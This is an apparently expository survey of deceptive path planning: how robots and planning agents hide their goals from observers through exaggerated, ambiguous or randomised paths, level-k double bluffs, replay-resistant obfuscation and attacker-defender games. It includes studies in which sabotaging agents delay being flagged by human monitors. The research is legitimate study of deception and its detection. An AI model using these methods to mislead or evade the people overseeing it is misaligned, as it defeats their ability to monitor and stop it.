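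The probability the observer assigns to the true goal is 1 when there are two possible goals and 0.5 when there are three. For the VIP's convoy, which has five possible destinations, it rises only from 0.2 before the convoy moves to 0.25 afterward, so the enemy learns little from the deceptive path.

If a share q of agents exaggerate and the others head for their real goals in the same way, the belief in D is 1 − q and the belief in each other goal is q/(n − 1). D remains the best guess until more than half of all agents exaggerate if there are two goals, or more than 80 percent if there are five. So an enemy who can send an assassin to only one destination may do best to choose the decoy, even when they suspect a trick.

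This protection depends on how the agent chooses the decoy. If it always picks the next destination clockwise, the observer can find the real goal by counting back one, however many goals there are. Using several decoys also weakens the protection. In the three-goal scenes of Study 1, some participants had the disc suggest one wrong goal, then the other, before moving to the real one. An observer who knows this pattern can rule out one goal after the first feint and another after the second, which leaves only the real goal.

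### Whether observers suspect deception

This argument applies only if the observer suspects deception, and Dragan and colleagues found several signs that people often don't. In Study 4, they recruited 120 people online to watch videos of a robot arm reaching for one of two bottles. People misled by the deceptive reach said that the arm's first movement would have been inefficient if the robot had wanted the other bottle, which is essentially the naive observer's reasoning. Some still found an innocent explanation when the arm turned. One thought the robot had only been trying to get its hand at the right angle.

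In Study 6, twelve people played a game against the robot in person. They had to guess which of two bottles it was about to grab and take that bottle first, and they scored higher for being faster. The robot reached directly for each bottle once in two practice rounds, then made a deceptive reach.

Afterwards, seven of the 12 players thought the robot had deceived them intentionally. Two others believed a programmer had designed the movement by hand, and three attributed it to the mechanics of the arm, one explaining that "it had to stretch its arm out". After the trick, players rated the robot significantly higher as an adversary and significantly lower for trustworthiness. Some said they trusted it less because they now knew what it could do, although it had broken no rules.

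Five of these players did not conclude that the robot had been trying to mislead them, even though they were in a competition and had just been fooled. A player who blames the arm's mechanics has no reason to read the next reach differently. But the sample is very small, and players had seen only honest behaviour in the practice rounds. They were also questioned after the deception, so their answers don't show how many were suspicious while the arm was still moving.

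One of the six participants in Study 5 anticipated suspicion and moved to the decoy in an ordinary way before turning to the real object. The participant said that in a game, an exaggerated movement would make an opponent suspect a trick. This participant preferred an opening with a high s in the calculation above, meaning one that honest people often make. Three of the other five exaggerated their movements, as most people had in Study 1.

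### Observers who have been warned

In *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested people who had reason to be suspicious. They showed 30 participants videos of agents in a warehouse, a hospital and a delivery network. They told participants that the agents knew someone might be watching, and asked them to prevent dangerous outcomes, such as a sabotaged robot touching a hospital scanner. Participants could flag an agent as suspicious and then stop it, or declare it safe.

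Each deceptive agent first covered half of the shortest route to its dangerous goal, then headed purposefully for a random place that was not a candidate goal. It repeated this until it was so close to the goal that deception was pointless. Other agents kept a safe and a dangerous goal about equally likely, or loitered near a dangerous one.

| Behaviour | Trials flagged as suspicious | Average steps before the flag | Distance to nearest dangerous goal at the flag |
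|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to a safe goal | 23% | 13.6 | 13.8 |
| Straight to a dangerous goal | 91.7% | 16.2 | 14.7 |
| Detours | 88.4% | 30.2 | 11.6 |
| Ambiguous | 84.7% | 23.9 | 11.3 |
| Loitering | 87.4% | 22.3 | 14.6 |

Participants who had been warned about deception flagged the detouring agents almost as often as those that went straight to a dangerous goal, but only after nearly twice as many steps. The detouring and ambiguous agents also got significantly closer to danger before anyone flagged them.

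The study can't show whether the detours aroused suspicion, because every agent that took one was heading for a dangerous goal. A button press shows only that a participant was uneasy, not which goal the participant had inferred. Recognizing that something is wrong is easier than working backward from a planner's path to its goal, and the participants did not know how the planner worked.

An observer who expects this deception could learn more about the goal. The places visited on the detours are random and carry no information about it, but each stretch between detours is the first half of a shortest route from where the last detour ended to the real goal. By comparing several stretches, the observer could narrow the possible goals to those that fit them all.

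### The price of suspicion

Participants in the same study also suspected innocent agents. They flagged 23 percent of the agents going straight to a safe goal and stopped 12.6 percent of them. They were much more likely to flag safe agents in the delivery network, where people in preliminary tests had often found the agents' actions hard to interpret.

Four-fifths of the behaviours in the study were dangerous, a share few real settings would match. If one agent in 100 were a detouring deceiver, the rest were harmless, and people flagged both kinds at the rates in the study, fewer than four in 100 flagged agents would be deceivers. Observers would probably become less suspicious if most agents turned out to be harmless, but they would then miss more deceivers.

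The strategic observer on the grid faces the same trade-off. Suppose again that one agent in ten exaggerates and that honest agents always go sideways first. After three steps left, the observer believes with probability 0.1 that the goal is R. An observer who can guard only one goal should guard L, unless leaving R open would do more than nine times as much damage as leaving L open. If the damage would be equal, the observer should guard L, as a naive one would.

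Rostobaya and colleagues found something similar when they replaced their equilibrium defender with one that used the naive formula. The attacker kept its equilibrium strategy and didn't exploit the change. On a 10-by-10 grid with obstacles, the expected amount of defence at the real target fell only from 11.4 to 11. On the larger grids without obstacles, the two defenders made the same choices and so did equally well. A naive observer can therefore do quite well if the agent hasn't tuned its path to the observer's weakness.

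Overestimating deception can be as harmful as ignoring it. If the true share of exaggerators is 0.1 and the observer assumes 0.9, the observer will predict R after three steps left and be wrong nine times out of ten. An agent that knows the observer expects deception could try a double bluff and walk directly to R.

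## The double bluff and the regress of levels

An agent attempting a double bluff moves directly to its real goal and hopes the observer will think the move is a trick. On the grid, it goes three steps right and six steps up, straight to R, and relies on the observer to reason that anyone who sets out toward R must want L. This path takes nine steps, against 15 for the exaggerated path, and is identical to the one an honest agent would take. Watching more closely won't help the observer, because the two agents differ only in what they expect the observer to think.

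An observer who knows about double bluffs can allow for them, and an agent can then allow for that. Economists describe this regress with level-k reasoning, a model in which a level-k player assumes that the opponent is at level k − 1 and chooses the best response. A level-0 player doesn't think about the opponent at all.

### Five levels on the grid

Suppose the observer has to guess the agent's goal after its first three steps, which lead sideways toward either the real goal or the decoy. The agent wants the guess to be wrong, and the observer wants it to be right. At level 0, the agent heads for its real goal, and the observer guesses whichever goal the agent is heading for. An observer who inverts this rule guesses the other goal.

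| Level | Agent | Observer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plain | Face value |
| 1 | Decoy | Face value |
| 2 | Decoy | Inversion |
| 3 | Plain | Inversion |
| 4 | Plain | Face value |

Each row follows from the row above it. For example, the level-2 observer expects a level-1 agent, who heads for the decoy, so it infers that the real goal is the one the agent is not heading for. The level-3 agent expects this and walks straight to the real goal, which is the double bluff. At level 4, both players return to their level-0 behaviour, so the pattern repeats every four levels and a level-40 player acts the same as a level-0 player.

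More reasoning therefore doesn't make an observer safer. An observer one level above the agent always guesses right. Two levels above, it guesses right only if the agent's level is odd. Three levels above, it always guesses wrong, because behavior repeats every four levels, so being three levels above is equivalent to being one level below. In the simplest example of a wrong guess, an honest agent walks to R while a level-2 observer guards L.

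The regress starts only if the agent gains more from the observer's wrong guess than it loses by walking six extra steps. Otherwise, it takes the plain path at level 1, observers at every level can take its movement at face value, and nothing changes from one row to the next. The double bluff requires no detour, because the plain path is both the shortest and the most deceptive choice against an observer who inverts.

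### Guessing in a mixed population

Real observers rarely know an agent's level, but they may have some idea of how common each behaviour is. The calculation for a mixture of honest and exaggerating agents extends to double-bluffers because they move exactly as honest agents do. If the goals are equally likely and honest agents always go sideways first, the chance that the apparent goal is false is still the share of agents who head for a decoy.

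If 30 percent of agents are honest, 50 percent decoy and 20 percent double-bluff, the probability that the apparent goal is false is one half, and the observer has no reason to prefer either goal. If the double-bluffers decoyed instead, the probability would be 0.7, and the observer should infer the other goal. If they were honest, it would still be one half, because honest agents and double-bluffers both move plainly toward their real goal. The observer therefore needs to know what share of agents move plainly, but not why they do.

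When exactly half the agents decoy, the path carries no information about the goal. An observer who initially assigned R a probability of 0.7 would still assign it 0.7 after seeing the agent take three steps to the left.

### Marbles and trains

The puzzle is older than game theory. In "The Purloined Letter" (1844), Edgar Allan Poe describes a schoolboy who wins every marble in his school at the game of even and odd. One player hides some marbles in a closed hand, and the other guesses whether the number is even or odd, winning a marble if right and losing one if wrong. If a simpleton wins the first round with an even number, the boy expects him to have just enough cunning to switch, so he guesses odd in the second. A slightly brighter opponent would think of switching, reject it as too obvious and hold an even number again, so against him the boy guesses even.

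The boy wins by judging how many steps ahead his opponent will reason and then reasoning exactly one step further. He judges this by copying the opponent's facial expression and waiting to see what thoughts come with it. Poe doesn't say what would happen if two such boys played each other.

Oskar Morgenstern, an economist who later helped to found game theory, illustrated that case with a Sherlock Holmes story in 1928 and again in 1935. In Arthur Conan Doyle's "The Final Problem", Holmes flees London on a train toward Dover, pursued by Professor Moriarty. Holmes expects Moriarty to hire a faster train and catch him at Dover, so he gets off at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's train pass. Morgenstern asked what would have happened if Moriarty had foreseen this and stopped at Canterbury as well. Holmes would have had to foresee that in turn and stay on to Dover, and so on without end.

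Morgenstern concluded that only an arbitrary decision, not further insight, could break the chain. He and John von Neumann later replaced the arbitrary decision with a calculated one, in which each side chooses at random with fixed probabilities. On the grid, each option has a probability of one half if detours carry no penalty.

### The feint at Calais

Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, considers players who do not reason at a fixed level but face a population in which some players do. He starts from the 1944 invasion of France, in which the Allies feigned preparations for a landing at Calais and then landed in Normandy.

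The model treats the feint as a message. The Allies announce a target, which does not itself lower their payoff, and can attack either place. The Germans hear the announcement and decide which place to defend. If everyone were fully rational and knew that everyone else was, the announcement would be useless. Whatever one side gains the other loses, so the Germans would ignore any announcement that helped the Allies.

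Crawford therefore assumes that some players on each side are boundedly rational and follow a fixed level. Some of these Allies lie, expecting the Germans to believe them, and others tell the truth, expecting the Germans to invert it. Some of these Germans believe the Allies' message, while others invert it. The remaining players on both sides are sophisticated. They know how common each type is and best-respond to the whole population, including other sophisticated players.

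The lecture slides *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations* give the game simple payoffs, exaggerated for clarity. The Allies gain 2 by attacking an undefended Calais, which lies closer to England, and 1 by attacking an undefended Normandy. They lose 1 if they attack the defended place. Each German payoff is the negative of the Allied one.

The shares in this example are invented. Half the Germans believe announcements, 20 percent believe the opposite, and 30 percent are sophisticated. Half the Allies lie, 30 percent tell the truth, and 20 percent are sophisticated.

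A boundedly rational Ally is certain how the Germans will react to an announcement, so it expects to win wherever it attacks. Since a win at Calais is worth twice as much as one at Normandy, all such Allies attack Calais. The liars announce Normandy and the truth-tellers announce Calais, which makes the truth-tellers double-bluffers.

A sophisticated German who hears "Normandy" knows that it comes from a liar and defends Calais. After "Calais", the chance of an attack there is 60 percent (30 truth-tellers against 20 sophisticated Allies, if the latter attack Normandy), and the German again defends Calais. A sophisticated Ally can predict all this and compare four plans:

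| Announce | Attack | Expected payoff to a sophisticated Ally |
|---|---|---|
| Calais | Normandy | 0.6 |
| Normandy | Calais | 0.5 |
| Normandy | Normandy | 0 |
| Calais | Calais | −0.4 |

The best plan is the historical one, to feint at Calais and land at Normandy, although a successful feint at Normandy followed by a landing at Calais would have gained more. Normandy is the better target because sophisticated Germans always defend Calais. If there were fewer than half as many sophisticated Germans as Germans who believe the feint, the reverse plan would be better.

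The sophisticated Germans lose every time they meet sophisticated Allies, even though they know that 40 percent of the Allies who announce Calais will land in Normandy. They defend Calais anyway because it gives them a higher average payoff. Averaged over all Allies, they gain 0.6, while the inverters gain 0.1 and the believers lose 0.9. Crawford describes equilibria of this kind, in which rational players exploit boundedly rational ones without being fooled themselves.

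The outcome depends on how many of the Allies are sophisticated. If more than 45 percent of all Allies were sophisticated and 30 percent still told the truth, Germans who heard "Calais" would do better to defend Normandy, and the sophisticated Allies would have to change their plan. When no fixed plan is stable, Crawford's sophisticated players randomise.

### How many levels people use

Since observers who reason too far do no better than naive ones, an agent has to know how far people actually reason. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, measured this with a contest unrelated to deception. In groups of 15 to 18, each person chose a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to a set fraction of the group's average won 20 German marks.

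If the fraction is two-thirds, a player who expects random choices, averaging 50, should pick about 33. A player who expects others to reason that way should pick about 22, and one more step gives about 15. Each further step lowers the number toward zero, the only choice that another step would leave unchanged.

In the seven sessions with a fraction of one-half or two-thirds, nobody chose zero in the first round. Almost half of the first choices were close to the numbers reached by one or two steps of reasoning from 50. In all ten sessions, including three with a fraction of four-thirds, only 6 to 10 percent of first choices reflected three or more steps.

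Stopping early was usually sensible. With a fraction of two-thirds, the best number to choose was about 25, so a player who reasoned all the way to zero would have lost. Over four rounds the numbers fell toward zero, but Nagel did not find that players generally reasoned more deeply. Most still went no more than three steps below the previous round's average, and two steps remained the most common depth.

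In the contest, each further step of reasoning brings a player's number closer to zero, so misjudging others by one step hardly matters at high levels. But on the grid, one more step can turn the right guess into the wrong one.

In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) assume instead that a player who takes k steps of reasoning expects a mixture of opponents from every lower step, in the right proportions, and overlooks anyone who reasons as far or further. The number of steps follows a Poisson distribution, whose only parameter is the average. Across 60 games, the median estimate of this average was 1.55, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.98 to 2.21.

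*Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions* (Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona, 2017) checked the assumption by having some participants predict how others had played. The predictors often expected a few naive players and others who best-responded to the naive strategy, which supports the idea of a mixture.

On the grid, the mixture removes the cycle. If players average 1.5 steps of reasoning, about 22 percent take no steps, 33 percent take one, 25 percent take two, and the rest take more. Step 0 again means plain movement for agents and face value for observers. Observers take movement at face value at steps 0 and 1 and invert it from step 2 upward. Every agent from step 1 upward expects more than half of the observers to take movement at face value, and therefore decoys. As a result, 78 percent of agents decoy and none double-bluff, however many steps they take.

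The double bluff returns once the average exceeds about 1.7 steps of reasoning. At an average of two, an agent benefits from it only after reaching step 4, which about 14 percent do. The endless cycle thus depends on each player believing that the opponent is exactly one level below. Camerer and colleagues found the same problem in a market-entry game, where this belief makes the predictions flip between odd and even levels.

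Their average also varied considerably between groups. In versions of Nagel's contest, it was 3.7 for game theorists and 3.0 for Caltech students, but 1.0 for chief executives and 0.1 for community-college students in groups of three. Raising the stakes from one dollar to four roughly doubled the average. It was below 1 in unpublished data on signalling games, where one player has to infer something hidden from another's move. Inferring a goal from a path is a task of this kind, so people watching a deceptive agent may reason less deeply than the overall average suggests. Camerer and colleagues suspect that updating beliefs about the other player uses memory that people would otherwise have for another step of reasoning.

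### Hide-and-seek with four boxes

Hide-and-seek is closer to the situation of the agent and observer than a number contest is, because one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding a match. In *Fatal Attraction*, Crawford and Iriberri (2007) reanalysed experiments by Ariel Rubinstein, Amos Tversky and others in which one player hid a prize in one of four boxes marked A, B, A and A, and a seeker could open only one box.

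If both sides chose at random, the seeker would find the prize 25 percent of the time. But in the main version, 40 percent of hiders and 45 percent of seekers chose the third box, which was marked A and was not at either end. A typical seeker could therefore expect to find the prize 32 percent of the time. The experimenters attributed this pattern to naive play. Crawford and Iriberri objected that such a consistent pattern in such a simple game probably came from players who thought strategically, but only for a limited number of steps.

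Their level 0 favours the boxes that stand out, the B and the two at the ends. The table shows how often players at each level then choose the third box. It also shows the share of players at each level that best fitted the results from six versions of the game, with 624 hiders and 560 seekers in all.

| Level | Estimated share | Hider chooses the third box | Seeker opens the third box |
|---|---|---|---|
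| 1 | 19% | Always | Never |
| 2 | 32% | Half the time | Always |
| 3 | 24% | Never | Half the time |
| 4 | 25% | Never | Never |

With these shares, the model predicts that 35 percent of hiders and 44 percent of seekers will choose the third box. The observed figures were 37 and 46 percent. The estimated share of level-0 players was zero, so according to the model, everyone's reasoning started from a naive opponent even though no players were naive. Level 5 makes the same choices as level 1, so this game also has a four-level cycle.

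Crawford and Iriberri also apply the levels to the 2004 poisoning of Viktor Yushchenko, a Ukrainian presidential candidate. A commentator had argued that a government wanting to kill an opponent wouldn't try it at a meeting with government officials. If investigators believed that, such a meeting would be the ideal place. If there were four meetings and only the one with officials stood out, a poisoner would choose that meeting at level 0, avoid it at levels 1 and 2, and choose it again at levels 3 and 4. An investigator would suspect it at levels 0 and 1, dismiss it at levels 2 and 3, and suspect it again at level 4. These choices match the table for the grid, with the obvious meeting in place of the plain path.

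### Whether the levels carry over

Shaun Hargreaves Heap, David Rojo-Arjona and Robert Sugden objected in 2014 that researchers can make a level-k model fit almost anything if they choose level 0 after seeing the data. They argued that a useful theory should specify in advance how level 0 behaves in any game. Using the same labels on the options throughout, they had the same people play hide-and-seek, games that both players win by matching, and games that both win by differing.

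In the matching games, most people chose the option with the odd label, so a level-k model has to assume that level-0 players favour it. If level-0 players behave the same way in the other games, the odd option should be common there too. It was much less common, and no level-k model with a constant level 0 could account for the results.

Crawford (2018), in *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*, replied that the test is too demanding, because even a naive player can tell a game of cooperation from a game of hiding, and people who want to match each other often reason differently, by asking what would work best for both of them. He defended fitting models to existing data as a normal way to discover patterns. He also pointed out that he and Iriberri had used the shares estimated from hide-and-seek to predict the results of two other experiments with similar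 games, and that the predictions were good for one and fairly good for the other.

This reply explains why one level 0 might not cover games as different as matching and hiding, but it is less convincing for hide-and-seek itself. Wolff (2017), in *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model*, ran four experiments to measure which boxes stand out to people. When any of these measures was used as level 0, the model no longer explained how people hide and seek. Wolff (2021) found that hiders tend to favor the same options as people betting on a lottery, so some of what looks like strategy may be a habit of choice.

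The choice of level 0 is better supported for movement. When Dragan and colleagues asked novices to draw a robot's normal path, all of them drew a straight line, which is independent evidence that plain movement is a reasonable level 0. The shares of people at the higher levels are much less certain, because they come from experiments with numbers and boxes. Crawford cites two further tests of whether people's levels carry over, and both found that they do only to a limited extent. One of them compared the same people as hiders and as seekers.

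An agent planning a double bluff can fail by slightly misjudging the observer's level. If the agent aims one level above the observer but misjudges the observer's level by one in either direction, the deception works at only half the levels in the cycle. If it is wrong by two levels, the observer guesses the real goal every time.

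## Deception that survives an observer who knows the method

A double bluff works only if the agent correctly guesses how far the observer will reason. An agent can avoid having to guess by using a method that works even when the observer knows it. Agents with different goals can follow the same path for as long as possible, so that even a strategic observer can't tell them apart until their paths split. Alternatively, an agent can choose randomly between plain and misleading paths, with probabilities set so that knowing them gives the observer no advantage.

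### The replay test

In 2018, Anagha Kulkarni and colleagues proposed a security standard for methods that hide an agent's goal. A method meets it if an observer who reruns the planner for every goal is always left with several candidate goals. Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco (2020), in *An Optimization Approach to Robust Goal Obfuscation*, call such reruns replay attacks. The exaggerated path on the grid fails this test at its first step.

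A plan that fits several goals can still reveal the real one to an observer who knows the method. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) explains that the planner's output may vary with which goal the user enters as the real one. The observer can then run the planner on each goal that fits and see which one produces exactly the observed behaviour.

In *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019) hide the real goal from an observer who knows the method by running the planner on a randomly chosen goal. They combine the real goal with k − 1 others picked at random, then pick one of these k candidates at random and enter it as the planner's goal. The planner searches for a plan whose visible effects fit all k candidates. Because that plan may lead to the wrong goal, they discard it and look for another that has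 the same visible effects but reaches the real goal. An observer who reruns the planner can at best discover the randomly chosen goal.

According to *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, the observer's chance of inferring the true goal is then at most 1/k, provided the goals are independent and the observer had no initial reason to prefer one. *On the Transit Obfuscation Problem* (2024) compares this kind of protection to k-anonymity, a data privacy principle that requires each person's record to be indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others.

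The method of Kulkarni and colleagues relies on the observer learning only part of what happened, and only after the agent has finished. In their example, informants at a port report that someone has loaded a crate onto a ship, but not which crate. The informants know the port's original stock, so they could identify the crate from what remains, unless the port takes in new crates before loading the ship.

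On the grid, the observer sees every step, and the agent reveals its goal by reaching it. Agents with different goals can therefore share only the first part of their paths.

Few people watching a robot could rerun its planner in their heads. In *Explicability?*, a survey of how observers interpret an agent's behaviour, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) noted that researchers had done surprisingly little work on how much observers can compute. The replay test avoids the question by assuming the observer can compute everything the planner can.

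### Paths that other agents take too

The ambiguous path on the grid passes the replay test for its first six steps, but it protects an agent bound for R only if agents bound for L also start with six steps up. Suppose agents bound for L have nothing to hide and toss a coin at each step to choose between left and up. Only one in 64 of them then starts with six steps up. If every agent bound for R takes the ambiguous path, the strategic observer's belief in R after six steps is 1/(1 + 1/64), or about 0.98, while the naive observer's is still one half.

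Using the same planner for every goal doesn't guarantee a shared path either, as adding a third goal, M, at (5,4) shows. M is also nine steps from the start. Masters and Sardina's planner heads for the position closest to the real goal at which some decoy still looks at least as likely. For R, that decoy is now M, only four steps from R, and the planner can send agents bound for R or M through (3,4). It still sends agents bound for L up to (0,6), where the naive observer finds L and R equally likely, but agents bound for R no longer go there. When the goal is L, an observer who reruns the planner therefore knows it by the fifth step at the latest.

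Bernardini and colleagues solve this problem by planning the paths to all destinations together. The agent chooses a set of paths, with at least one for each destination, and then picks at random among those that lead to its real goal. The observer may know the whole set. The agent's disclosing distance is how far it still has to travel when its movements first fit paths to only one destination, so a shorter distance means better deception. They rate each set by the longest disclosing distance among its paths. Their algorithm finds either the set that uses the fewest resources while keeping this distance within a chosen limit, or the set with the shortest distance within a given resource limit.

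They prove that such a set needs only two patterns. Destinations that lie close together can protect each other if the agent follows a path that suits both and turns toward one only when it is near them. An isolated destination needs such a pair to protect it, so some agents bound for the pair first head for the isolated destination and turn away just before reaching it.

With L, R and M on the grid, nine-step paths are enough to hide every goal until two steps remain. Agents heading for R sometimes go up the middle, like those heading for L, and sometimes go through (3,4), like those heading for M. To hide every goal until only one step remains, some agents heading for R and M must first come within two steps of L, which makes their paths 15 steps long.

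No set of paths can hide all three goals longer than that, however long the paths are. Bernardini and colleagues prove that every map has such a limit. On the grid, the limit depends on the distance between the two closest goals, here R and M. With only L and R, the limit is two steps, which the ambiguous path already achieves because it forks three steps from R and the next step reveals the goal.

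Bernardini and colleagues also consider an agent that chooses each path separately. For each of four destinations on a 10-by-10 grid, it picks the path that could stay ambiguous for longest if agents bound elsewhere used any path within the budget. Once the observer learns which paths the agents actually use, one destination has no protection. With a jointly planned set of paths of the same cost, an agent can take four steps toward that destination before revealing it, even if the observer knows the set.

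This guarantee only prevents the observer from being certain. Suppose L, R and M are equally likely, and agents bound for R choose evenly between their two nine-step routes. An observer who sees an agent go straight up to (0,6) then assigns L a probability of two-thirds. If more agents bound for R went up the middle, L would be better protected, but M would be easier to recognise.

Hiding a goal requires less extra travel when the observer has blind spots. In a small example with four destinations, agents that use only shortest paths may reveal their goal three steps early if the observer sees every junction, but at most one step early if it sees only some of them. In tests on larger grids and city maps, the travel required fell sharply at certain disclosing distances, where new forks allowed shorter routes. The calculations were practical even for large maps, taking less than four minutes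 on average for 12 destinations on a 200-by-200 grid.

On the grid, an agent bound for R that walks 15 steps by way of L does so only to protect agents bound for L, since the nine-step path through (3,4) would hide its own goal just as well. If every agent bound for R took the shorter path, agents bound for L would lose that protection. The agent of Bernardini and colleagues avoids this problem because it chooses its paths before it has a particular goal and then keeps to them. In an equilibrium, an agent needs no such commitment, because it can't do better by switching to another path.

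### Lying half the time

Dragan and colleagues describe a simple game between a robot with two possible goals and a person who guesses which one is real. The robot either tells the truth, by heading visibly for its real goal, or lies, by exaggerating its movement toward the decoy. The person either trusts the movement and names the goal it suggests, or distrusts it and names the other. The table shows the person's payoffs, and the robot's are the same numbers with the opposite sign.

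| | Robot tells the truth | Robot lies |
|---|---|---|
| Person trusts | 1 | −1 |
| Person distrusts | −1 | 1 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable, so the levels of reasoning cycle. Suppose the robot lies with probability p. The person's expected payoff is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p from trusting and 2p − 1 from distrusting. The person gains by always trusting the robot if p is less than one half, and by always distrusting it if p is more than one half. At exactly one half, both choices yield zero, so knowing p doesn't help. By the same reasoning, the person has to trust the robot half the time.

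In a mixed strategy, a robot chooses at random with fixed probabilities. The observer may know the probabilities but must not be able to predict the next choice, so a robot that alternated between truth and lies would soon become predictable. In their study of repeated deception, Dragan and colleagues had the robot lie first and then choose between truth and lies with equal probability.

Their game treats truth and lies as equally cheap, but an exaggerated path is longer than a plain one. Let V be what the agent gains from a wrong guess, c the cost of the detour, and t the probability that the observer trusts the movement. The agent's expected payoffs are

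plain path: (1 − t)V

exaggerated path: tV − c

The agent is willing to mix only if these are equal, which gives

t = 1/2 + c/(2V)

and an expected payoff of (V − c)/2. This equilibrium requires V to be greater than c. Otherwise, lying doesn't pay even if the observer always trusts the agent, so the agent takes the plain path.

The detour on the grid adds six steps. If each step subtracts 1 from the agent's payoff and a wrong guess by the observer adds 20, the observer trusts the movement 65 percent of the time and the agent's expected payoff is 7. The penalty for the detour makes the observer trust the movement more often, but the agent still lies half the time. The detour doesn't affect the observer's payoff, so one half is still the only rate of lying that gives the observer no reason to prefer trust or distrust.

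The table gives the agent's expected payoff for these values.

| Agent | Observer always trusts | Observer always distrusts | Observer trusts 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always plain | 0 | 20 | 7 |
| Always exaggerates | 14 | −6 | 7 |
| Each half the time | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The mixed strategy earns 7 whatever the observer does, so the agent doesn't need to know how far the observer reasons. But against a trusting observer, it earns only half as much as always exaggerating.

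If the observer has to guess within the first six steps, the agents can do better by sharing the ambiguous path. The observer then has to guess blindly and is wrong half the time, which is worth 10 to the agent, and the agent takes no detour. This is also an equilibrium, because an agent that unexpectedly started sideways would gain nothing as long as the observer trusted such a start between 50 and 80 percent of the time. Mixing plain and exaggerated paths is therefore most useful where the map has no short path that agents with different goals can share.

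### A game of attack and defence

Real observers often act throughout the journey instead of making a single guess, so *The Eater and the Mover Game* (Rostobaya, Guan and colleagues, 2023) judges deception by what the observer does instead of what it believes. In the game, one player travels to one of two possible goals to collect resources. The other player doesn't know which goal is real and tries to consume as many of those resources as possible.

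The 2025 attack-and-defence game by Rostobaya and colleagues develops this idea. The earlier game used an open grid and an observer who prepared for the worst case, while this one allows obstacles and other maps, and both sides care about the average result. The defender reinforces one of the two targets after each move.

In the equilibrium that Rostobaya and colleagues found, the defender follows a simple rule. It calls the target with the higher prior probability the primary target and keeps track of the closest the attacker has come to it. After each move,

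probability of defending the primary target = new progress toward it / length of the move

Otherwise, the defender reinforces the other target. Progress counts as new only if it brings the attacker closer to the primary target than ever before. When every move has length 1, as on the grid, the rule involves no chance, and the defender reinforces the primary target after each step that makes new progress and the other target after each step that doesn't.

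An attacker bound for the primary target must eventually cover the whole distance to it. Each unit of new progress adds one unit of expected defence at that target, so the total equals the length of the shortest path, and detours can't reduce it. Only an attacker bound for the other target can benefit from deception, and its best path against the defence rule often starts out toward both targets.

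An attacker bound for the primary target can begin on the same path without lengthening its route, unlike an agent bound for R that takes the 15-step route by way of L. In the equilibrium, the attacker does this just often enough to keep the defender undecided. In the 10-by-10 example of Rostobaya and colleagues, the primary target has a prior of 0.6 and the other target 0.4. The attacker bound for the primary target stays on the shared path to its end with probability 2/3, and otherwise leaves earlier for its own target. Since 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, the two kinds of attacker are equally common on the last part of the shared path, and the defender there has no reason to prefer either target.

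The table shows the expected defence at the real target when this attacker faces the equilibrium defender and when it faces a defender who uses the naive formula.

| Real target | Prior | Equilibrium defender | Naive defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 0.6 | 15 | 8.3 |
| Other | 0.4 | 6 | 15 |
| Average | | 11.4 | 11 |

The averages are close, but the two defenders succeed against different attackers. While the attacker is on the shared path, the naive defender mostly reinforces the other target, which works well when the attacker is going there. But an attacker bound for the primary target that stays on the shared path to its end meets only five units of defence there.

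An attacker who knew that the defender was naive could lower the average defence to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 15 = 9 units by always staying on the shared path to the end when heading for the primary target. That is two units fewer than the equilibrium attacker faces. The equilibrium defender can guarantee an average of at least 11.4 units against any attacker.

### The price of robustness

To compare maps of different sizes, Rostobaya and colleagues use a measure called the Value of Information:

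Value of Information = (U₀ − U) / U₀

U₀ is the average defence the real target would receive if the defender knew which target was real. The attacker would then take the shortest path, so U₀ is the average shortest distance. U is the average defence the real target actually receives. The result is the share the defender loses by not knowing the goal. A value of zero means the attacker gained nothing from deception, and a negative value means the attacker would have done better to announce its target and go straight there.

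On the original grid with equal priors, U₀ is 9. The table shows U for three kinds of path, averaged over agents heading to L and agents heading to R. The informed defender knows which kind of path the agents use.

| Path | Naive defender | Equilibrium defender | Informed defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 9 | 7.5 | 9 |
| Exaggerated | 4.5 | 8 | 15 |
| Ambiguous | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The ambiguous path is the attacker's equilibrium strategy. For the first six steps the defender can only guess the goal, so on average it puts three units at the real target. It adds three more in the last three steps, once it knows the goal. The total is six against each of the three defenders, which makes the Value of Information one third.

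Against a naive defender, an attacker who exaggerates faces only 4.5 units, 1.5 fewer than on the ambiguous path. If the defender is informed, the same attacker faces nine more units than on the ambiguous path. Exaggerating is therefore worth the risk only if the attacker is more than 85 percent sure that the defender is naive.

The defender also gives up some protection to be robust. When attackers exaggerate, the equilibrium defender puts 8 units at the real target, while an informed defender puts 15 there. But if the informed defender were wrong and the attackers took plain paths, it would reinforce the wrong target at every step.

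Rostobaya and colleagues also used the Value of Information in their comparison on 20-by-20 grids, where ambiguity did better than exaggeration but worse than the equilibrium strategy. They kept the start, the targets and the priors of 0.6 and 0.4 fixed, and varied the share of cells with obstacles from zero to 40 percent.

The average Value of Information fell as the number of obstacles grew, but it varied more from grid to grid. Some arrangements of obstacles keep the routes to the two targets together for longer, which helps the attacker, while others separate them early.

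The positions of the targets matter even on open ground. Suppose we move L and R to (−6,3) and (6,3). They are still nine steps from the start but now twelve steps apart, so agents can share only the first three steps. The average defence at the real target rises to 7.5, and the Value of Information falls to one sixth. If L and R are at (−9,0) and (9,0), no step toward one brings the agent closer to the other, so the agents can't usefully share any steps and the Value of Information is zero.

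Whether deception helps the attacker also depends on where it starts. In one example from Rostobaya and colleagues, the attacker can benefit from taking a shared path from one starting position, but does best to walk straight to its target from another.

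## What happens when observers learn from being fooled

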